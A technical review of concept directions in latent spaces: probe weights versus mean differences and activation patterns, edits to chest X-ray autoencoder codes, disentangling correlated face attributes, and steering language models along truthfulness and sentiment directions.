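In 31 brain-imaging tasks, Varoquaux and colleagues found that averaging weights across subsets of the data made them more stable but lowered accuracy by a couple of percentage points for some probes. Penalties that set most weights to zero made the weights much less stable, because neighbouring points have similar signals and the choice between them is almost arbitrary. The researchers also point out that a method that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. A trustworthy direction must be stable, but checking stability cannot reveal an error that every sample shares.

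### Differences between collections

Averaging raised the similarity between NIH and CheXpert from 0.10 to 0.41 by cancelling noise that differed from probe to probe. Under the same model, unlimited averaging would raise it to 0.10/√(0.18 × 0.13), or about 0.65, which would still leave the two directions about 49 degrees apart. This rough estimate, from one finding, suggests that much of the disagreement comes from sampling but that a substantial part does not.

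One likely reason is that the "no atelectasis" group contains different kinds of patients in each collection. About 38% of CheXpert's X-rays are labeled with effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with about 12% of NIH's. Effusion is therefore probably much more common in CheXpert's "no atelectasis" group, and the mean difference depends on that group as much as on the X-rays with atelectasis.

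The comparison group can even obscure the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained vectors for features of skin lesions. When they used comparison images labelled as lacking the feature, vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often most similar to each other. With random comparison images this pattern disappeared, but the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors for opposite concepts were similar because they shared a comparison group.

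Probes trained on ordinary photographs show the same sensitivity. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained probes for 32 concepts inside one scene classifier, once with each of two collections of labelled images. The average AUROC was 0.92 with one collection and 0.88 with the other, but the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08. For "rock" the cosine was slightly negative, although both probes detected rocks well (AUROC 0.93 and 0.83). They suspect that the directions differ because the collections contain different images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

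### Latent Shift

Maksudov and colleagues compared their edits with Latent Shift, the method for which Cohen and colleagues built the autoencoder. Latent Shift needs no probe. It starts from a target classifier f that someone wants explained and moves the code along the gradient of that classifier's output:

z' = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here D is the decoder and λ is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the code most increases the classifier's score for the decoded image. If that score were a linear function of the code, w·z + b, the gradient would be w for every image and the method would reduce to a probe edit. Because the decoder and classifier are nonlinear, each X-ray gets its own direction.

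The classifier also determines the length of the edit, λ. Cohen and colleagues search for values of λ that lower the classifier's prediction by 30% and raise it by 5%. Their published search changes λ in steps of 10 and stops at 1,000 at the latest. Maksudov and colleagues report a step size of 10 and, in a list of settings, a maximum of 1,000. They may have taken both numbers from this search, in which case 10 is the search increment rather than the full length of the edit.

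### Overlap with the radiologists' boxes

To check where the edits changed the image, Maksudov and colleagues compared the difference maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings in NIH X-rays. Following Cohen and colleagues, they kept only the strongest pixels of each map, as many as the box contains. The score is the area shared by the kept pixels and the box, divided by the total area they cover together. If a fraction q of the kept pixels falls inside the box, the score is q/(2 − q).

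| Finding | Latent Shift | NIH, single probe | NIH, average | CheXpert, single probe | CheXpert, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.363 | 0.142 | 0.219 |
| Atelectasis | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Effusion | 0.143 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.039 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | – | – |

Maksudov and colleagues write that their method does worse than Latent Shift. The one exception is cardiomegaly, where the averaged NIH direction places about 53% of the map inside the box, compared with 44% for Latent Shift. For atelectasis, the shares are about 8% and 18%. Averaging raised the score in six of the eight comparisons and lowered it for effusion and nodules in the NIH data.

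The exception is weaker evidence than it looks. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, Latent Shift scored between 0.21 and 0.35 for cardiomegaly, depending on the target classifier, while a simple map of the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels reached 0.45. The heart is also large and always in roughly the same place, so a single map used for every patient might score well. Scoring each box against another patient's map would show how much of the 0.363 is specific to the patient's X-ray.

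A low score also means different things for the two methods. Latent Shift is supposed to show what the target classifier uses, even if that lies outside the box. Its scores for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it) were 0.02 to 0.03. One of the two radiologists who reviewed the explanations thought the classifier was reacting to chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If so, a good explanation should highlight the tube. A probe edit is supposed to change the finding itself, so changes outside the box are more likely to be errors.

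### Small findings and changing positions

Maksudov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on smaller findings. One is that the autoencoder does not reproduce small features well enough. Cohen and colleagues had already found that when an X-ray passes through it unedited, a classifier's score for a finding that is present drops by 0.12 on average. But for one of their classifiers, the drop was 0.13 for both atelectasis and cardiomegaly, so reconstruction alone does not explain why one edit works so much better than the other.

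The Latent Shift scores also help explain the poor results, assuming that both methods used the same autoencoder. Both methods fail on nodules, as expected if the decoder cannot produce them. But for atelectasis, effusion and masses, Latent Shift scores at least twice as high as the averaged NIH direction. The decoder can evidently change the right area to some extent, so the probe's direction must be part of the problem.

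The other suggested reason, that small findings appear in different parts of the lung, fits this pattern better. A probe edit adds the same vector to every code. If some entries describe the left lung and others the right, a probe trained on patients with disease on either side will have weights on both sets. Its edit then changes both lungs, even if only one is diseased. If half of the map is in the wrong lung, the score cannot exceed 1/3. If the changes are spread evenly over ten possible places, the limit is about 0.05. Latent Shift can avoid this because it computes a new direction for each X-ray.

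Nicolson and colleagues showed that concept vectors can depend on position in this way. When they trained vectors on images with stripes only in certain places, the largest weights were in the matching parts of the network's activations. When stripes could appear anywhere, the weights were evenly spread on average, although individual vectors might still favour particular places. Averaging such vectors makes the direction more stable but spreads the edit over more of the image. For atelectasis, training a separate probe for each part of the lung might therefore work better than averaging more probes, provided the labels record where the disease is.

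## Classifier weights compared with known concept directions

Training a probe on more images makes its weights more stable, but their direction can still be wrong for editing. The weights point in the direction that best separates codes with a concept from codes without it, whereas an edit should follow the direction in which codes change when only that concept changes.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained why classifier weights differ from known concept directions. They wrote for brain researchers, who often took a large classifier weight as a sign that the corresponding brain region was involved in a task. They warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

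### Weights that cancel unrelated variation

In their simplest example, one measurement records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance, so the best weights are (1, −1), which subtract out the disturbance. The lung in the fracture edits may have a similar explanation, in which the probe uses an entry of the code only to cancel out position.

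The cancellation can also be partial. Suppose codes have two entries and average (−1, 0) without the concept and (1, 0) with it. The mean difference m is (2, 0), so the concept changes only the first entry. Within each group, both entries have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, perhaps because lighting affects both:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

When the second entry is high, the first is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to the concept. A good probe therefore subtracts part of the second entry from the first. If the codes in each group follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the best weights are

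w = Σ⁻¹m = (5.56, −4.44)

This vector points along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees away from the mean difference. If we score codes along (1, −0.8), the two groups' averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 0.6. If we score them along the mean difference, which uses only the first entry, the gap is still 2 but the standard deviation is 1. The AUROC is 0.99 for w and 0.92 for the mean difference.

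But w is the worse editing direction. A typical code without the concept, (−1, 0), has a logit of −5.56. Moving it along w until its logit reaches 5.56, the value for a typical code with the concept, takes it to (0.22, −0.98). The first entry moves only 61% of the way to its average for codes with the concept, and the second drops by almost one standard deviation, although the concept does not affect it. If lighting makes the entries vary together, the decoded image will probably show the concept in different lighting.

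An entry that carries no information about the concept can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two measurements have correlations of 0.83 and 0.04 with the label, yet the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). Keeping only the larger weight would produce an edit that changes only the uninformative measurement. This is another objection to keeping only a probe's largest weights, as Lu and colleagues did with their hierarchical autoencoder.

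### Recovering the mean difference

Multiplying the weights by the covariance undoes the cancellation:

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹m = m

In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues call this product an activation pattern. Each entry is the covariance between one entry of the code and the probe's score, so the pattern describes how codes change as the score rises.

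They use the covariance of all the codes together, so it also includes the difference between the groups. With groups of equal size, this raises the variance of the first entry from 1 to 2. The product becomes (1.36, 0), which has the same direction.

They tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 samples of 64 measurements. A disturbance made up 60% of the data, noise 30% and the signal only 10%. The table shows how strongly the logistic regression weights correlated with the signal's true pattern:

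| Penalty on the weights | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| On their absolute values | 0.65 |
| On their squared length | 0.76 |

After the weights were multiplied by the covariance, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The resulting patterns also varied less across data sets than the weights did, so Haufe and colleagues consider it more justifiable to average patterns than weights. This suggests that Maksudov and colleagues might have gained more from averaging their chest X-ray probes if they had first converted them to patterns.

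Real recordings gave similar results. Electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads smoothly across the scalp, so a correct pattern should look as if it came from a single source. For five components of a scalp recording, the best-fitting single source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the pattern, but 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights.

The equation Σw = m holds exactly for least-squares probes without a penalty and only approximately for others. With a strong penalty, the conversion can make the direction worse. As the penalty in ridge regression grows, w turns towards the mean difference, which is (2, 0) in the example. Multiplying (2, 0) by the covariance of all the codes gives (4, 1.6), which is 22 degrees away from the mean difference. The heavily penalised probe no longer cancels the effect of lighting, so its score varies with lighting and the pattern includes lighting.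 Computing the mean difference directly from the labels avoids this problem and requires no probe.

### The cheapest edit relative to the data's spread

Moving along w is the shortest way to change the classifier's score by a given amount only when distance is measured in the code's own units. Codes may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, so a move of the same length can be ordinary in the first and unrealistic in the second. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring a move d as the square root of d·Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance of the codes, so that one standard deviation counts as 1 in every principal direction.

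To find the cheapest move by this measure, multiply all codes by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that makes their entries uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Ordinary distance in the new coordinates equals Mahalanobis distance in the old ones. A probe that gives the same scores must have the weights Σ^(1/2)w, and the shortest move runs along them. Converting that move back to the original coordinates multiplies it by Σ^(1/2) again, so it runs along Σw. Raising the logit by c therefore takes the move

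d = c·Σw/(w·Σw)

In the example, the shortest edit from a logit of −5.56 to 5.56, measured against the spread within the groups, takes the code from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which is from one group's average to the other's. Its length by this measure is 3.33, compared with 3.47 for the edit along w. Its ordinary length is 2, compared with 1.56 for the edit along w. The difference in length relative to the spread is small here but can be much larger if the codes vary far more in some directions than in others.

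### What standardising does to the edit

Preechakul and colleagues' rescaling of each entry to unit variance goes part of the way towards this edit. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the entries' standard deviations. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation means that the same probe needs weights Dw to produce the same scores. The edit adds s·Dw to the rescaled code. Undoing the scaling multiplies this by D, so the raw code changes by

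s·D²w

The diagonal of D² contains the variances of the entries. If the entries are uncorrelated, D² equals the full covariance matrix and the edit follows the activation pattern. Otherwise, standardising corrects for the scale of each entry but not for the correlations between them. In the example, the variances across all images are 2 and 1, so D²w points along (2, −0.8). This direction is 22 degrees from the mean difference, while the raw weights are 39 degrees from it.

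Without standardising, a change of units can make the weights a much worse match for the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that in logistic regression without a penalty, an entry's weight shrinks by the same factor as the concept's effect on that entry grows. The mean difference instead changes by the same factor as the concept's effect. Multiplying the first entry by ten in the example would point the weights along (0.1, −0.8), which is 83 degrees from the mean difference.

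### Pairs of images that differ only in the concept

The true direction for a concept in a trained network is usually unknown, so Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Subtracting the network's activations for one image from those for the other gives the true direction for that pair.

The researchers used three sets of images. In the first, of skin lesions, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs. In the second, of children's hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group. The third contained computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, and the researchers swapped the defining part to make the second image of a pair.

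Pahde and colleagues then compared the mean difference with the weights of a support vector machine at each of the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The mean difference had a higher average cosine similarity to the true directions at every layer and for all three sets, while the weights separated the images better. The trend was the same for two other networks and three other kinds of linear probe. Rescaling the activations brought the weights closer to the true directions, but the mean difference was still closer.

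The design partly guarantees this result. If a concept occurs at random, the mean difference estimates the average of the paired differences, which is almost exactly what scores highest on the test. The experiments are more informative about the weights, because they confirm that the cancellation in the two-entry example also happens in real networks. Most of what appears with a bird's defining part is random, so the experiments provide less evidence about correlated concepts.

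These are also the internal spaces of classifiers, which have no decoder. A direction closer to the true one should give a cleaner edit, but the comparison included no decoded images.

### Consequences for concept tests and shortcut removal

The test by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues checks whether a network's score for a class rises when its activations move along a CAV. If the CAV is wrong, the test measures sensitivity to something other than the concept. Suppose the score is the second entry of the code in the two-entry example. The concept does not affect that entry, so a test with the mean difference correctly finds no sensitivity. A test with the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), finds a slope of −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the concept lowers the score.

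Pahde and colleagues checked this on the birds. A network can recognise each class only by its defining part, so the score should respond to that part in every image. The mean difference gave the maximum test result for all three networks, while probe weights gave it only for ResNet18 and fell short for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The result measures how far the test score is from 0.5, so a network that always responded in the wrong direction would also get the maximum. However, maps of the network's sensitivity show that the mean difference picked out the correct part of the bird with the correct sign.

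The direction matters even more for removing a shortcut, such as a network's use of a timestamp to diagnose melanoma. Pahde and colleagues retrained the network with a penalty on the squared slope of its output along the CAV. If the CAV is wrong, the network can keep the shortcut without incurring the penalty. In the two-entry example, a network with the gradient (0.8, 1) has a slope of zero along (1, −0.8), yet adding the concept still raises its score by 1.6.

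The table shows the accuracy of the networks when every test image contained the timestamp or the extra brightness:

| Network and shortcut | Before correction | Corrected with SVM weights | Corrected with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
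| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The mean difference did better in five of the six cases. The improvement was largest for VGG16 and the timestamp, where accuracy on unaltered images fell by only two percentage points (0.82 to 0.80). For ResNet18 and the timestamp, it fell by eight points (0.84 to 0.76), so the correction apparently also removed something useful. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the mean difference did worse for ResNet18 and brightness because other relevant signals may correlate with that direction.

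They still recommend probe weights for deciding whether a concept is present, as in models that score an image for a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores. These models need accurate scores but don't have to move latent codes.

### Concepts that occur together

The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, found this problem in an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs. His editing direction was the mean difference between smiling and unsmiling faces in CelebA, and removing a smile also made the face more masculine.

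This happens because, by his counts, men make up 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones. If smiling and gender have additive effects on the code, the mean difference for smiling equals the effect of smiling minus 0.13 times the effect of being male. Subtracting it to remove a smile therefore adds 13% of the male effect.

Smiles and open mouths overlap much more, since 75% of the smiling faces have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the others. The mean difference for smiling therefore includes 52% of the effect of an open mouth.

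In such cases, probe weights can be closer to the true direction than the mean difference. Suppose smiling adds 2 to the first entry of a code, an open mouth adds 2 to the second, and each entry has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. With White's percentages, the mean difference for smiling is (2, 1.04), which is 27 degrees from the true direction. A least-squares probe points along (8, 1.06), which is 8 degrees off. The second entry varies widely within both groups because some people in each have their mouths open, so the probe gives it little weight. Multiplying the weights by the covariance would bring back the 27-degree error.

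Neither the probe's raw weights nor the weights multiplied by the covariance are a better estimate in general. Multiplying by the covariance corrects weights that cancel unrelated variation, but it also brings back correlated concepts that the probe had partly removed.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same weakness in the mean differences that Pahde and colleagues recommend. In classifiers trained on CelebA, the directions for smiling, high cheekbones and an open mouth were very similar, and adding a necktie could also add a moustache. They address this by training all the directions together with a penalty on the squared cosine between each pair. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular and distinguished the concepts nearly as well as before.

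That accuracy is weak evidence that the new directions are correct. The penalty also assumes that the true directions are perpendicular, and it would introduce its own error if they were not. They are perpendicular in the smiling example, where the mean difference for an open mouth is (1.04, 2). Turning the two directions apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1). Projecting the open-mouth direction out of the smiling direction instead would overshoot and leave the smiling direction 27 degrees off on the other side.

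### Balancing the examples

White removed the gender bias by duplicating images until smiling was equally common among men and women. The smiling and non-smiling images then had the same average gender, so gender cancelled out of the difference between their means. He balanced smiles against open mouths in the same way and got a separate direction for each. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) applies the same idea to linear classifiers, balancing smiling and gender across the examples for other attributes.

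*Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* extends balancing to four attributes of generated faces: glasses, gender, smile and age. These have 16 possible combinations. The method repeatedly picks a combination at random and then a face with that combination, until it has 1,000 codes. It uses the mean difference of these codes as the editing direction. The table shows how much adding glasses with PGGAN changed three attribute scores, ignoring the sign:

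| Editing direction | Glasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, random sample | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| The same after projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference, balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The balanced direction has a stronger effect on glasses and smaller side effects than the projected one. The first and last rows differ in both the sample and the estimate, so the table alone does not show whether balancing caused the improvement. In a separate test on balanced samples, a stronger penalty on the support vector machine reduced side effects and barely weakened the intended effect. The mean difference, which is the limit of a very strong penalty, did best.

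The small sample may matter more to that last result than cancelled variation, since 1,000 codes of 512 numbers leave the weights poorly determined. Balancing also slightly changes how the selected codes vary. Cancelled variation is not an obvious explanation because PGGAN's random codes vary equally in all directions, so with unlimited random data a least-squares probe would point along the mean difference anyway.

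The four balanced directions were nearly perpendicular, although the method did not require it. This supports the assumption behind Erogullari and colleagues' penalty, at least for these attributes in this kind of latent space.

Balancing becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows, because each new attribute doubles the number of combinations. The researchers had a million generated faces and only four attributes, but they still ran out of faces with rare combinations when they increased the sample to 10,000 codes, and the side effects grew. Reusing faces from the rare combinations reduced the problem.

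Balancing also requires a label for each attribute being balanced. White tried to sharpen blurry images by subtracting the mean difference for CelebA's "blurry" label, but this also made them brighter. He concluded that the labellers were more likely to call dark images blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he could not balance it. Instead, he blurred a large set of training images with a filter, encoded both versions and took the difference between the average codes. The new direction sharpened images without brightening them. This method uses pairs of images as Pahde and colleagues' does, but in a space with a decoder. It works only for changes that a program can make to an image.

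### Regressing the codes on all labels

Regression can separate correlated concepts without a balanced sample. A probe predicts a label from the code, whereas this regression predicts the code from all the labels at once:

z = constant + a·(smiling) + b·(mouth open) + noise

Each label is 1 or 0, and the vectors a and b are the effects of smiling and an open mouth on the code. With White's percentages, the mean difference is a + 0.52b for smiling and b + 0.52a for an open mouth. Subtracting 0.52 times the open-mouth difference from the smiling difference leaves 0.73a, and dividing by 0.73 gives a. In the numerical example, (2, 1.04) − 0.52·(1.04, 2) is about (1.46, 0), and dividing by 0.73 gives the true effect of smiling, (2, 0).

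For any number of labels, least squares solves all these equations together:

A = Cov(z, y)·Cov(y)⁻¹

Here y is the list of labels, and each column of A is the direction for one concept. Haufe and colleagues use the same formula with the scores of several probes in place of labels. Unlike balancing, the formula does not need examples of every combination of labels, so it remains practical with CelebA's 40 attributes. But if two labels nearly always agree, few images can be used to separate their effects, and the estimates become noisy.

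The formula assumes that the effects are additive. If smiling changes men's codes differently from women's, no single direction is correct for both groups. A balanced sample then gives the simple average of the two effects, while regression gives more weight to the group with more images and a more even split between smiling and unsmiling faces.

Including every available label can also be a mistake. A regression with labels for both age and grey hair gives an age direction that leaves hair colour unchanged. This direction is suitable for testing whether a classifier reacts to wrinkles, but not for showing how someone will look at 70.

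With enough data and accurate labels, each estimate points in the true direction under different conditions:

| Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Probe weights (least squares) | No other concept correlates with the label, and variation along the true direction is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it |
| Mean difference | Nothing else that affects the code correlates with the label |
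| Mean difference on a balanced sample | Everything that correlates with the label is balanced |
| Regression on all labels | Every correlated property has a label, and the effects add up |
| Paired images | The two images differ only in the concept |

Probe weights can also be right if errors happen to cancel, but nobody can count on that without knowing the true direction.

### Separate directions for reading and writing

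One can also keep both vectors and use each for what it does well. The weights w measure how strongly a concept is present, and a second vector a changes it. Extending Bender and Morik's step formula to any target logit t gives the edit

z' = z + ((t − w·z − b)/(w·a))·a

where b is again the probe's constant. In the first example, with a = (2, 0) and a target of 5.56, this takes (−1, 0) to (1, 0). If a is the activation pattern Σw, the denominator is the variance of the probe's score. It is therefore always positive, so the edit cannot go in the wrong direction, as it could with an arbitrary choice of a.

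*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) describes a method that learns these pairs without labels from a classifier's activations for small image patches. The method finds the reading directions by sorting the patches into clusters, with a penalty for putting a patch in many clusters. People name the concepts afterwards by comparing each cluster with labelled images.

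The writing direction for a concept starts from the activation pattern, which is the covariance between the activations and the reading direction's score. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that this fails when concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so the pattern for "car" across all patches also contains "less tree". They therefore calculate the covariance only over patches that contain the concept. They assume that, among patches that show a car, how strongly the car registers is independent of the other concepts.

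A further training term pushes each reading direction to be perpendicular to the writing directions of all other concepts, so that adding a tree does not change the score for "car". Another term moves the activations to the point where every concept's score is on its decision boundary, and rewards directions for which the classifier's own prediction becomes uncertain there. This favours concepts that the classifier uses.

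Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with three mutually exclusive concepts and two sources of disturbance. The pattern restricted to patches that contained the concept recovered the true directions perfectly, as did the full method, without labels. The ordinary pattern was less reliable, even with the concepts' exact strengths.

The artificial data satisfied the independence assumption exactly, but real images often won't. Broad smiles tend to come with wide-open mouths, so a writing direction for smiling computed from only smiling faces would still open the mouth. Restricting the examples also rules out ordinary yes-or-no labels, because every remaining example has the same label, so the label has no covariance with anything. The method therefore needs a score for the concept's strength, and a probe trained only to detect smiles may not rank them correctly by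 strength.

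## Detecting and steering concepts in language models

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called the hidden state. A probe can detect a concept such as positive sentiment from this vector. Adding another vector to the hidden state, called steering, can make the text that follows more positive, with the later layers acting as the decoder. Language models therefore offer a second test of whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best one for changing it. Researchers can measure the effect of steering from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without a second network to score the result.

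In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran this test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

They compared a whole series of directions between two extremes:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹m, rescaled to length 1

Here m is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0, w_λ is the covariance-adjusted discriminant Σ⁻¹m, the best detector if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction turns towards m. In the earlier two-entry example, with m = (2, 0) and a covariance of 0.8, w_λ points along (1 + λ, −0.8). Its angle to m is 39 degrees at λ = 0, 22 degrees at λ = 1 and 4 degrees at λ = 10.

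Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance of an entry, which is 1 in the example. Their hidden states had several thousand entries, more than the number of examples. Σ therefore had no inverse and a very small λ would mostly have fitted noise, so even a good detector needed some λ.

The truthfulness test used questions with true and false answers from the TruthfulQA data set. It measured how much steering changed the difference in log-probability between the true answer and the best false one. The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each test review was cut off after 24 words and followed by "Overall, the experience was". The steering effect was the shift in odds from eight negative next words, such as "terrible", to eight positive ones, such as "great".

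### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Any push can be made stronger by making it longer, so the comparison needs a common limit. Equal length is a poor choice because steps of the same length disturb a model by different amounts in different directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead limited the side effect on text unrelated to the concept. They took 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia articles and compared the model's predictions for the next token with and without steering:

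K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(v)·log(p₀(v)/p₁(v))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and p₀ and p₁ are their probabilities without and with steering. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering does not change the predictions. For each model and concept, the limit on K was the value produced by a fixed step along the mean difference. These limits were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. For comparison, if a model gave two words a probability of 50% each, shifting them to 53% and 47% would give a K of 0.0018.

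They steered at six step sizes along each direction and interpolated to find the effect at the limit on K. For small steps, K grows with the square of the step size, so they interpolated in √K. If two neighbouring steps had K values of 0.0004 and 0.0016, a limit of 0.0009 would lie halfway between them, because its square root, 0.03, is halfway between 0.02 and 0.04.

At the same K, steps along directions near the best detector could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as steps along the mean difference. If the steps had been equally long, those directions would have had only about half the side effect of the mean difference, and the test would have understated what they can do.

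### The best detector steered less well

Detection worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The two ranges did not overlap for either concept in any of the three models.

The contrast between detection and steering is clearest in Gemma. Its mean difference for truthfulness barely detects true answers (AUROC 0.60), yet steering along it shifted the answers about as much as in Qwen, where the mean difference detects them much better.

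Assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour explains most of the pattern. A direction's effect, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect, is then its cosine with the mean difference times the relative length of its step. Near the best detector, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46. With a cosine of 0.25 and a step 1.3 times as long, the predicted effect is about a third of the mean difference's. Across the 14 directions tested, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. They were too low for sentiment, where the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference evidently helped as well.

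Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers in each model, using six directions. Directions nearer the mean difference tended to steer better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The count somewhat overstates the evidence because neighbouring layers of a model are not independent. It also includes late layers of Gemma where steering barely affected truthfulness, so the ranking of directions there means little.

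### An intermediate direction and the choice of texts

For sentiment, some directions between the two extremes steered better than the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used half of the test data to choose the best direction and the other half to measure its effect, which was 27% to 56% larger than that of the mean difference. For truthfulness, the gain was at most 10%.

However, they had estimated the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review and then steered on the 24-word prompts. In a second run, the probe read the same prompts that they steered. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives the steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect:

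| Concept and model | λ = τ, different texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, different texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
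| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the intermediate direction's advantage for sentiment vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. This is probably because whole reviews had given a poor estimate of the mean difference for the short prompts. In LLaMA, the mean difference from matched texts had a larger effect than the one from whole reviews (1.04 compared with 0.85), with half the side effect. In Gemma, it had the same effect with three quarters of the side effect. In Qwen, it did not improve.

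Steering still favoured larger values of λ than detection did in all six cases, but the gap was sometimes small. For sentiment in LLaMA, the best detector was now at λ = 32τ, one grid step from the best steering directions. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now beat the mean difference by 30%, mostly because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect. The mean difference is therefore a good default for steering, but not always the best choice.

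The gap between detecting and steering is even smaller for a third concept, whether a model knows the answer to a question. Sadeghi and Becker trained probes to predict which trivia questions a model would get wrong, then steered towards "unknown" to make it reply "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, steering with the best detector's direction produced 73% to 100% as many additional refusals as steering with the mean difference.

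### Trained probes and other limits

Sadeghi and Becker computed all these directions from the formula for w_λ. They did not train any probes with logistic regression or a support vector machine, and a trained probe may point in a different direction. When the vectors have more entries than there are examples, a weakly penalised logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin, while a strong penalty can bring a probe close to the mean difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference in two models. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. If Sadeghi and Becker's simple model holds, even a cosine of 0.80 would preserve most of the steering effect. The cosine between a trained probe and the mean difference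 is therefore a quick first check on how much steering effect the probe would lose.

The measured effects are also changes in probabilities. A direction can make the true answer more likely without making it the model's answer.

A small side effect on neutral text does not guarantee a small one elsewhere. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models along mean differences for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user, using step sizes that kept the estimated loss on three standard tests within three percentage points. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which those tests did not include, still fell by 10 points on average, although with only 64 problems most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

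### Steps along random directions

When a large step along a concept direction changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be the size of the disturbance rather than the concept. Comparing the result with that of an equally large step in a random direction helps to distinguish the two.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered OLMo-3.1-32B with a trained probe. They asked the model for long stories and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the next event would be social, meaning that it changes a relationship between characters. They then added the probe's direction, or a random perpendicular direction, to the hidden state at every token while the model wrote 100 new stories per condition. Without steering, the average share of social events was about 40%, and the table shows the change from that baseline. The step size is in standard deviations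 of the hidden states along the probe's direction.

| Step size | Towards "social" | Away from "social" | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 points | −24.4 points | −6.6 points |
| 32 | +26.1 points | −32.7 points | −7.8 points |

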